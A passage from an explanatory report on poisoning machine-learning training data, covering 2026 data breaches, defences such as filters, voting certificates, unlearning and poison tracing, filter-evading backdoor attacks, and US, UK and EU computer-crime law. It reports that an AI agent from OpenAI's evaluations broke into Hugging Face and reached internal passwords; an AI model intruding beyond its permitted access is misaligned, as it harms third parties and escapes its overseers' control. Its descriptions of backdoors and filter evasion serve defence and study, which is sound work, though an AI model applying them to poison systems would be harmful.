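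Closer comparisons suggest that having the training data may matter less than knowing the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues designed their warfarin poison on substitute patient records, it did at least as much damage as poison designed on the real ones. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the bullseye polytope attack rarely worked when the attacker did not know the victim's network. An outsider who stole the company's scans would therefore have only part of what a clean-label attack on one patient requires, and the scans would help little with a crude backdoor.

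### Thefts and tampering in 2026

Several companies that handle training data confirmed break-ins during 2026, including Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a group called TeamPCP had planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

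A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Reports that the data included customers' datasets were unconfirmed. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor also faced lawsuits over its handling of data.

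Dataset theft is better established at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that intruders got in twice in October and reached datasets and billing records. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that they reached incomplete models. Fireworks said it had found no effect on its training product and attributed the attacks to criminals who wanted to sell access to language models. The known victims include Uber drivers whose licences were stolen. Notices from three states list about 7,870 people.

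In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face and used flaws in the site's system for processing datasets to reach internal passwords, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). OpenAI later said that its unreleased models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face published a detailed account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). An intruder with that kind of access might be able to alter data that thousands of developers use, but the break-in does not prove that anyone did.

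These cases show theft and unauthorised access, but none is a confirmed case of someone altering a training set and corrupting a supervised model. Few such cases have been confirmed, and the clearest are still the campaigns against spam filters. This may be partly because the attacks are hard to notice. Uber could tell its drivers that their licence details had been stolen, but a company may never find out that poisoned data made its classifier misjudge one patient's scan.

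Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used their expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M, they found none that looked malicious.

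## Can poison be found, or a corrupted model repaired?

The obvious way to look for poison is to have people check the training examples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well professionals do this. They made 16 sets of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each set. They then recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned a different three inspectors to each set. The inspectors had to decide whether each image was clean and correctly labelled.

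The inspectors were good at spotting wrong labels. They caught 91.7% of the poison when the attacker had changed only the labels, and about 89% when the attacker had changed both labels and images. In the five attacks that altered the images but left the labels correct, they missed over 86% of the poison, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images.

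These results may not apply to a radiologist checking the company's scans, because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and the researchers did not test larger ones. But a radiologist's skill is in recognising disease, and clean-label poison usually leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged.

### How filters work

Automated filters mostly examine the features that a network computes from an image. In 2018 Tran, Li and Mądry proposed one called spectral signatures. To use it, the company would first train a network on all its scans, including any poisoned ones. A program then takes each class in turn, records the features of every scan, and finds the direction in which they vary most. A scan's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction:

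$$\text{score}_i = \big( (f(x_i) - \bar f)\cdot u \big)^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the list of features for scan $x_i$, $\bar f$ is the class average, and $u$ is the direction of greatest variation. The company removes the scans with the highest scores and trains again.

This works if the poison causes more variation than anything else. Suppose the network has two features. One reflects the patient's size and has a variance of 2. The other has a variance of 1 among clean scans, and a bright square in the corner raises its value by 5. If 10% of the "do not refer" scans have the square, the variance of the second feature rises to 3.25, so the filter ranks scans by that feature and gives the poisoned ones the highest scores. If only 1% have the square, the variance is about 1.25. The filter then ranks scans by patient size and removes those of unusually large and small patients. A later filter, SPECTRE,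 estimates how clean examples vary and rescales the features so that this variation is equal in every direction. Patient size would then have a variance of 1, and the second feature, at about 1.25, would again vary the most.

Activation clustering divides the examples in each class into two groups by their features in the network's last layer, and flags the smaller group. It relies on the poisoned examples forming their own group. In a clean class, the smaller group it flags might consist of children's scans.

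Nearest-neighbour checks also use the labels. Deep k-NN compares each training example with the $k$ others whose features are closest to its own, and flags it if its label differs from their most common label. This suits feature collision, where the poison is a healthy scan with the features of a tumour, because most of its neighbours should be real tumour scans labelled "refer".

Other filters compare the training data with a reference set verified as clean. They can be very accurate, but they depend on the reference set containing no poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images and uses 100 clean images for reference. It caught 99.95% of the poison from a BadNets attack. After the researchers put one poisoned image among the 100, it caught 3.1%.

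Human inspection cannot guarantee that purity. If 1% of the company's scans had invisible changes and its inspectors did as well as those in the study, a reference set of 100 scans they approved would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one poisoned scan. The paper's method, META-SIFT, is designed to select the reference set automatically. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, which tends to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Against a wide range of attacks, every image it selected was clean.

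### SAGE

An expert who examines images carefully enough to certify some as clean will probably also find some poisoned ones. Most filters don't use the poisoned images, but Han and colleagues designed SAGE to learn from both kinds.

SAGE needs a network that gives similar images similar features. The researchers trained one on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. At each step, a program predicted the labels of some images from the labels of similar ones, then adjusted the network to improve the predictions. To find poison, SAGE applies the same rule to a small verified set:

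$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}}$$

The number $c_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of training image $i$ are to those of verified image $j$, with a maximum of 1. The value $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. The result estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned, and SAGE removes the image if the estimate is at least 0.5.

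In the CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set had 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to each poisoned image and 0.5 to each clean one. The formula gives 0.85, so SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to each clean image were 0.7, the formula would give 0.42 and the image would stay.

Han and colleagues tested the feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching attacks at three strengths each, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. EPIC, one of the competing filters, drops examples whose gradients are far from those of the other examples. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the nine settings.

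| Filter | Poisons found, out of 500 | Images removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15–100% |
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 | 0–5% |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 | 0–20% |
| META-SIFT | 24–105 | 1,000 | 15–60% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 | 0–15% |

SAGE found nearly all the poison and discarded no more than 2% of the training set, but 35% to 51% of the discarded data was clean. The comparison is a little unfair to META-SIFT because it selects a small clean set, and Han and colleagues turned it into a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

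The number of poisons found is better evidence about these defences than the attack's success rate. In one gradient-matching test, META-SIFT found only 24 of the 500 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 20%. Across the gradient-matching tests, clean accuracy also fell from about 95% to between 88% and 91% under every defence, including SAGE, which removed very little data. Some other difference in how the researchers trained the defended models may explain part of both drops.

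SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. The next table gives attack success rates for Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, with the range of clean accuracy in the last column. FLARE is a filter that examines every layer of the network.

| Filter | Narcissus | Patch on difficult images | Blended pattern | Faint stripes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
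| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

An attacker who can get past the classifier a third or half of the time still has a useful backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons. Even so, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six.

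An expert may also have to examine many more scans than the verified set contains. If 1% of the company's scans were poisoned and the expert picked scans at random, they would have to examine 200 carefully, on average, to find two poisoned ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, they would have to examine 4,000. The choice of clean examples matters too. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find most of the rest, and it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

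Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the expert certifies a poisoned image as clean, or if the attacker knows how SAGE works. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though each one would probably then be less effective. They warn that SAGE may work less well on medical images because its network was trained on ordinary photographs.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

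Knowing the filter can help an attacker a great deal. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed three attacks that evade a broad range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many earlier attacks failed against the same filters because their designers had not taken filters into account.

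The classifier with six training numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the company discards any example more than 2 away from the median of its class. This removes the crude poison, a 14 labelled A. An attacker who knows the rule adds three 4s labelled A instead. The median of class A rises from 2 to 3.5, so the filter keeps all three and discards the genuine 1. The added 4s move the boundary from 5 to 5.5, and discarding the 1 moves it to 5.7.

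### A guarantee by majority vote

Testing a filter covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds for every kind of poison, as long as the amount is limited.

They use the kind of majority vote described earlier, with a separate classifier for each group of scans. A fixed rule assigns each scan to a group using only that scan's own content, so adding or deleting one scan changes only one classifier. (Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by the number of groups.)

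Suppose the company trains 50 classifiers. For one patient, 36 vote "refer" and 14 vote "do not refer", and "refer" wins any tie. Each vote that changes sides narrows the lead by two, so the number of additions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{36-14}{2} \right\rfloor = 11$$

Altering a scan counts as a deletion plus an addition, because the new version may belong to a different group. The guarantee therefore covers five altered scans. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

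The method lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, the individual classifiers were right 56.4% of the time and the vote was right 70.2% of the time, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network trained on the whole set. For half of the test images, the vote was both correct and safe against nine additions or deletions. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and half of the votes were correct and safe against only five changes. The method did much better on the MNIST digits, which are easier to learn from a few examples. With 1,200 groups, accuracy was 95.9% and half of the answers were safe against 448 changes.

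On harder tasks, the guarantee is too small to cover the best attacks. Narcissus altered 25 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 50 changes. A vote among 50 classifiers can never guarantee safety against more than 25 changes.

Levine and Feizi get a much better result when the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn features from all the images and needs labels only for its own group. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 1,000 classifiers was right 89.0% of the time, and half of its answers were safe against 392 flipped labels. This method would protect the company against a dishonest labelling firm but not against the contractor, who alters the images.

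*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. These voting methods may have little room left to improve. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, they are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that their classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn.

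### Retraining and fine-tuning

If the company finds out about the contractor after selling the classifier, the surest repair is to discard the parameters and retrain on clean data. If it kept the original scans, it can have someone else convert them and train on the new copies.

Retraining on a filtered version of the poisoned set is riskier. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) examined cases where the developer has identified only some of the poison. When an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not eliminate the effects. In a training set of 50,000 images, the manipulated examples left would number 100, four times as many as Narcissus used.

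Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the model and train it a little longer on clean data. This often fails against a backdoor. In the linear classifier with the bright square, for example, clean scans don't contain the trigger, so training on them leaves the trigger's weight $v$ unchanged. Retraining from scratch on clean scans would remove the backdoor because $v$ would start near zero and the scans would not increase it.

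Fine-tuning works better if the company knows the trigger and can add it to correctly labelled scans. Two repair methods, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, work out a pattern that acts like the trigger, add it to some clean images, and fine-tune the model on them. Zeng and colleagues tested both on traffic signs, using 1,000 clean images. Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 97.4% to 18.8%, and I-BAU cut it to 12.6%. When eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned instead, the backdoor's success rate after I-BAU was 81.8%.

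### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data on request. It might also remove poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. The tests used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, that judged whether film reviews were positive.

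None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. The simplest, continuing to train on the clean examples, worked well against indiscriminate poisoning but typically failed against targeted poisoning. The strongest indiscriminate attack had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced the effect of targeted poisoning on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. After indiscriminate poisoning, it reduced the image classifier's accuracy to chance.

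The usual test of unlearning could have led the company to think its model was clean. The test checks whether someone with access to the model can tell that a given example was in the training set, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added random noise to some of the training images and applied the unlearning methods to those images. They could still detect the noise's influence by comparing the noise with the model's gradients.

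The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples shift a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that the shift is at right angles to anything training on clean data would correct, as with the weight $v$. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations, but the researchers did not test either on whole neural networks.

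Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the developer had identified the poison, and tested unlearning on flipped labels and backdoors. Some methods worked, but results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) accepts that unlearning often fails to remove poison and argues that this makes poison a particularly good test of whether a model has lost the influence of its data. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), an observer may be able to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one even when all the data was clean.

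Results are mixed when the developer knows only part of the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse once the known share falls below 80%. One encouraging exception is Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a BadNets backdoor when the developer had identified just 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method probably works best when the damage is in a few parameters, as it may be with a simple patch. The original version, one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, did not fully remove the gradient-matching poison.

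### Tracing the poison

When the classifier misses a patient's tumour, the company gains an example of the failure, which a filter lacks. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start from one such error and trace it back to the training examples responsible.

One program estimates, for each training example, how the model's parameters would differ if the model had not learned from it. The program then divides the training set into two groups, each made up of examples with similar effects. It fine-tunes the model to unlearn one group and checks whether the model has become less confident in the wrong answer. If it hasn't, that group is clean and the program sets it aside. The program then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can set no more aside.

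Shan and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of attack and dataset, tracing 1,000 errors for each. Tracing one error took between two minutes and three and a half hours. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In the CIFAR-10 test with BadNets, the program's rates imply that it would find about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. Influence functions did much worse on the same task, with precision and recall below 69%.

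Attackers who knew about the tracing program could do little to evade it. When they made the poisoned examples in one face-recognition attack look more like clean ones to the program, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, and even then 95.9% of the examples the program identified as responsible were poisoned. The program can also help show whether poisoning was involved. When Shan and colleagues tested it on ordinary mistakes and evasion attacks, it attributed none of them to poisoning.

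Other researchers have extended the idea. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poisoned training data from as little as one affected test example, then retrains the model without that data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants who corrupted a shared model.

But tracing works only if the company notices the error and still has the training data. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might construct an error that the program would trace to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

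### Proving who altered the scans

Tracing identifies files, but the company needs other records to connect those files with a person. Hashes can narrow down when a change happened. If the company recorded a hash of each scan when the contractor returned it, and stored the hashes where nobody could edit them, then a poisoned scan that still matches its hash has not been altered since delivery. Hashes recorded before the scans went out would also show whether the hospital's originals had changed in the meantime, and a list of file names would show which scans never came back, which tracing cannot detect.

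The company cannot use hashes to tell tampering from the contractor's legitimate changes. It needs the original images, so that someone else can repeat the conversion and cropping and compare the results pixel by pixel with what the contractor delivered. If only the contractor's version has a bright square in the corner, the square did not come from the hospital.

The kind of log that Cinà and colleagues recommend can show which account had the file at the time, but someone else may have used the contractor's password. Shan and colleagues note that the company must also be confident that nobody has tampered with the records, and they regard reliable tracking of training data as an unsolved problem.

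It's harder to prove that the contractor meant to do it, because a faulty cropping program can also leave a bright square in the corner of a scan. The pattern of the squares may help, since a software fault would normally affect scans regardless of their labels. If half of all the scans are labeled "do not refer", the chance that 20 scans affected by a random fault would all have that label is about one in a million. The company would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a fault that affected only the scans from a clinic whose patients were mostly healthy.

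## Is poisoning a training set a crime?

Suppose the company can prove that the contractor altered the scans to spoil the classifier. A US federal prosecutor would probably turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the country's main law against hacking. Congress wrote it in the 1980s with break-ins in mind, but part of the Act covers people who do damage, whether or not they broke in. The contractor has therefore probably committed a crime, even without breaking into anything.

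### Breaking in and doing damage

The relevant U.S. offences are in section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a)(2) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Subsection (a)(5)(A) makes it a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorization by knowingly transmitting a program, code, a command or information. Both offences concern "protected" computers, which in practice means almost any computer with an internet connection.

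Congress defined damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of information, data, a program or a system. The definition doesn't include confidentiality, so a thief who guesses a password and copies the company's scans commits the access offence but does no damage. Emailing the company a virus does damage even if the sender never logs in.

Two related offences, (a)(5)(B) and (C), are easier to prove. (B) covers a person who recklessly causes damage, and (C) covers a person who causes both damage and financial loss, even without recklessness. But both apply only if the person had no authorization to access the computer at all, so they can be used against an outsider but not against the contractor.

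The maximum sentence depends partly on what the computer was used for. A first offence under (a)(5)(A) normally carries up to one year in prison, but this rises to ten years if the offence causes one of several listed harms. These include a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, counting the cost of restoring data, and the actual or potential impairment of one person's medical diagnosis or treatment. A prosecutor could therefore seek ten years for poisoning a chest-scan classifier without identifying a patient who was harmed. The maximum is 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and life if someone dies.

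### How the offences apply to poisoning

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, to show researchers which experiments on live systems might be illegal. In its hypothetical case, the attacker is a paying customer of an image-recognition service who submits images and has agreed to terms of use based on Google's. The customer cannot see the training data, but the service retrains on its customers' feedback.

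At the time, US appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorized access. Four had read it broadly, to include using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one that an employer's policy forbade. Three had read it narrowly, to require getting past a technical barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning is not an access offence on the narrow reading, because the customer uses the service as any other customer can, but that it might be on the broad reading, because the terms of use banned interfering with the service.

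The damage offence didn't depend on this dispute. The customer knowingly transmits poisoned feedback that impairs the model's integrity, so the researchers considered poisoning a *prima facie* violation, meaning that the facts fit the offence unless the accused has a good answer to them. They did not consider evasion a violation, because someone who adds noise to an X-ray to fool a trained classifier makes it give a wrong answer but does not impair it.

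The researchers also presented their findings at a security conference. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, poisoning was the only main type of attack they discussed there that would cause damage. Kendra Albert, one of the four, said attacks on machine learning were generally more like playing the card game Go Fish than hacking a computer.

The paper's argument about damage is only a few sentences long, and no court had tested it. One step is weaker than it needs to be, because Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the poisoned queries as "code" or "commands", and a defence lawyer could object that a picture is neither. A prosecutor could avoid that objection by calling the picture "information", which the statute also lists.

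### What Van Buren settled

The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) ended the disagreement about improper purposes. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. Van Buren had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

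The Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three. The majority held that people exceed authorized access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". If people are allowed into a part of the computer, their reason for going there doesn't matter. She wrote that under the government's broader reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be breaking the law.

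The company gave the contractor access to every scan, so opening the scans with bad intentions was not an access offence. If the labels were in a separate, password-protected file and the contractor got into it, that access was unauthorised. In a footnote, the majority left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can be purely contractual, such as a term forbidding the contractor to open a label file that had no password.

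The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes the same uncertainty about website terms and cease-and-desist letters, but predicts a narrow reading of the gate metaphor. At least one appeals court has since read the CFAA narrowly. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Third Circuit held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025) that the Act does not cover breaches of workplace computer rules.

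Justice Thomas objected in dissent that an employee who deleted every file on a computer minutes before resigning would now be immune if the employee could properly have altered each file in some other circumstance. His objection applies to the access offence. The majority did not narrow the damage offence, and it gave the corruption of files, which is close to what the contractor did, as an example of the harms that the definition of damage focuses on.

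### Permission to edit and permission to damage

The contractor's best defence is probably that the company gave permission to alter the scans, since that was the job. But in the damage offence, the words "without authorization" apply to the damage, and a similar defence failed in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas ran the computer systems of a software company, deleted hundreds of its backup files, and resigned. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because his employer had not permitted that particular damage. By the same reasoning, permission to crop a scan doesn't cover hiding a trigger in it.

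It is harder to say what the contractor damaged. If the contractor edited the scans on the company's own server, the files there no longer match the originals, which looks like a plain loss of integrity. But if the contractor worked on a laptop and sent back finished files, the company received bad scans, and nothing already on its computers changed.

A prosecutor could argue that the poisoned scans make the training set less reliable, or that the model is a damaged program. The second argument is harder to make because no clean version of the model ever existed. The prosecutor would have to compare the model with the one that clean scans would have produced, and the defence could answer that the program was badly made, not damaged. A spam filter that retrains every night doesn't raise this problem, because the prosecutor can compare it with a version from before the poisoning.

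It is also unclear whether a backdoor counts as damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a description of damage that covers the corruption or deletion of files and any loss in the completeness or usability of data. A classifier with a backdoor may be as accurate on clean data as one without, so the defence could argue that it is just as usable. The prosecutor could reply that Congress listed integrity as well as availability, and that a program with a secret rule its owner never wanted has lost its integrity even if nobody has used the trigger. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, since the definition covers "any" impairment.

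The delay between the poisoning and the harm probably wouldn't help the contractor, even though the company ran the training program. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

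Intent could be the weakest part of the prosecution's case. Because the contractor had access to the scans, the prosecutor has to prove that the contractor intended the damage. If a faulty cropping program left the bright squares, the contractor has committed no offence under (a)(5)(A), even if a careful person would have noticed them. A contractor who knew the squares might spoil the classifier but didn't care might also escape this charge.

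### When the public supplies the training data

The law is least clear when a developer invites strangers to contribute examples. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, imagine a lender that trains a model to tell risky from cautious behaviour and asks internet users to supply and rate examples. Teenagers upload thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated as cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.

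Calo and colleagues say the CFAA would certainly apply if the teenagers had bypassed a security measure and changed the model's treatment of skateboarding by hand. But the teenagers filled in a form, which could be seen either as planting a trojan horse or as following the lender's flawed rules. The researchers cite *United States v. Kane* (2015) in support of the second view. Kane had discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but would not apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security.

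*Kane* is not a very close match, though, because the defendant exploited a flaw already in the machine, while the teenagers created theirs. Calo and colleagues describe two cases more helpful to a prosecutor. In one, a man sent thousands of emails to a single address to disrupt a website. In the other, a group flooded a business with emails and phone calls. The senders used channels open to anyone, and the courts still applied the CFAA, so an open channel is not a complete defence to a damage charge. But those messages made it hard for the recipients to use their systems, which a batch of false ratings usually would not do.

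In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) are fairly confident about data that the public does not help create. They write that carrying out the warfarin attack on a real healthcare dataset could plausibly violate the CFAA. They are less sure about systems with open-ended purposes that learn from conversation, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They leave open when an innocuous input becomes malicious and at what point a system counts as damaged.

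False training data and damage to the model are easier to identify for a scan classifier than for a chatbot. If a user corrects the classifier by clicking "do not refer" for a scan with an obvious tumour, a radiologist can testify that the correction is false. A classifier that learns to miss such tumours is worse at its only task. A chatbot meant to learn how people talk has no comparable standard, because an offensive message is a true sample of how some people talk.

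Clean-label poisoning would be harder to prosecute, even in the hospital case, because a prosecutor could not point to a false statement and would have to prove the uploader's intent. A surrogate model on the uploader's computer, with a record of which perturbations worked best, would be strong evidence of intent. The CFAA also covers attempts, so the uploader could be guilty even if the poison had no effect.

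An attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures doesn't enter anyone else's computer, so an access charge would almost certainly fail. A damage charge would be possible if a court accepted that the attacker caused the transmission of the pictures and meant to damage the models trained on them.

The table applies the two US offences to variants of the scan case. The answers are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of these variants.

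| Who does what | Access offence, (a)(2) | Damage offence, (a)(5) | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor alters scans that the job requires opening and saving | Probably not | Probably yes, if intentional | Whether a model can be damaged if it was never clean |
| The contractor gets into a password-protected label file and changes labels | Yes | Probably yes, if intentional | Little, unless the only barrier was a term in the contract |
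| An outsider breaks into the server and alters scans | Yes | Yes, even if only reckless | Little beyond proving who did it |
| A member of the public uploads altered scans through an open form | Probably not | Arguable | Whether the upload is damage or an ordinary use of the form |
| A thief breaks into the server and only copies the scans | Yes | No | Little, unless the thief planned to poison the data later |
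| The contractor keeps a private copy of the scans | Probably not | No | Whether other laws apply, such as those on trade secrets |

The last two rows show how much *Van Buren* matters in cases of theft. The person who breaks in and the contractor may end up with identical copies, but only the first has bypassed a restriction on access. For a first offence of copying, the maximum is usually one year in prison, or five if the thief acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A thief who wanted the scans to design poison could therefore face the longer sentence.

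Someone who bribes an insider may still be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In a civil case, Moxie Pest Control accused a rival of paying Moxie's sales representatives for data from a password-protected system. The Tenth Circuit let the CFAA and trade secret claims proceed in January 2026, according to IP Update's *Case exterminated too soon*.

### The United Kingdom

The contractor would be easier to prosecute in Britain. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised and intending to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about those results is also enough. The reference to reliability fits poisoning well, because a poisoned training set may be complete and easy to use but still unreliable.

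English judges have taken a broad view of reliability. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case about a plot to extort money from the financial news company Bloomberg, the court held that making a computer record a message as coming from someone who did not send it impairs the reliability of its data. An image recorded as a faithful conversion of a hospital scan seems comparable if the contractor has added a trigger to it.

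Under the British Act, an act is unauthorised unless somebody responsible for the computer has consented to it. The company consented to conversion and cropping, and the contractor knew this did not include adding triggers. If the contractor edited the files on a personal laptop, the unauthorised act would be putting the altered files onto the company's computers.

Consent also has limits when a system is open to the public. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that the owner of an email server normally consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the server. The same reasoning could apply to someone who uploads altered scans through the company's form to spoil the classifier. *Lennon* therefore gives a British prosecutor a clearer answer to the skateboarding puzzle than anything in the CFAA does.

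Because recklessness is enough, section 3 could also cover a contractor who altered the scans as a prank, knowing this might impair the classifier. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA creates a separate offence for an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, if the offender intended that damage or was reckless about it. If the damage caused or risked is death, illness or injury, the maximum is life imprisonment.

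Someone who breaks into a computer system and only copies the scans commits an offence under section 1, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. If they did it to prepare for poisoning the training set, section 2 raises the maximum to five years.

### The European Union and the Budapest Convention

EU Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to criminalise certain conduct in their own law. Article 5 covers illegal data interference, which means intentionally and without right deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data, or making it inaccessible. States may exclude minor cases. Conduct is "without right" if the owner or another right holder has not authorised it, or if national law does not permit it.

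The contractor who edits scans on the company's server easily fits this description. So does one who poisons the training set by deleting most of the scans of a rare disease, because deletion is one of the listed acts. In Germany, for example, the charge would probably be data alteration under section 303a of the Criminal Code.

Adding new examples to a training set fits the Directive less well. The Directive mentions "inputting" data only in Article 4, on system interference, and that offence requires that the system be seriously hindered or interrupted. A backdoored classifier that gives the right answer for nearly every patient is not seriously hindered. If a member of the public uploaded altered scans, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the retraining altered or damaged the model. That argument is reasonable because the Directive's definition of computer data includes programs,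 but it requires treating the company's own training run as how the uploader committed the offence.

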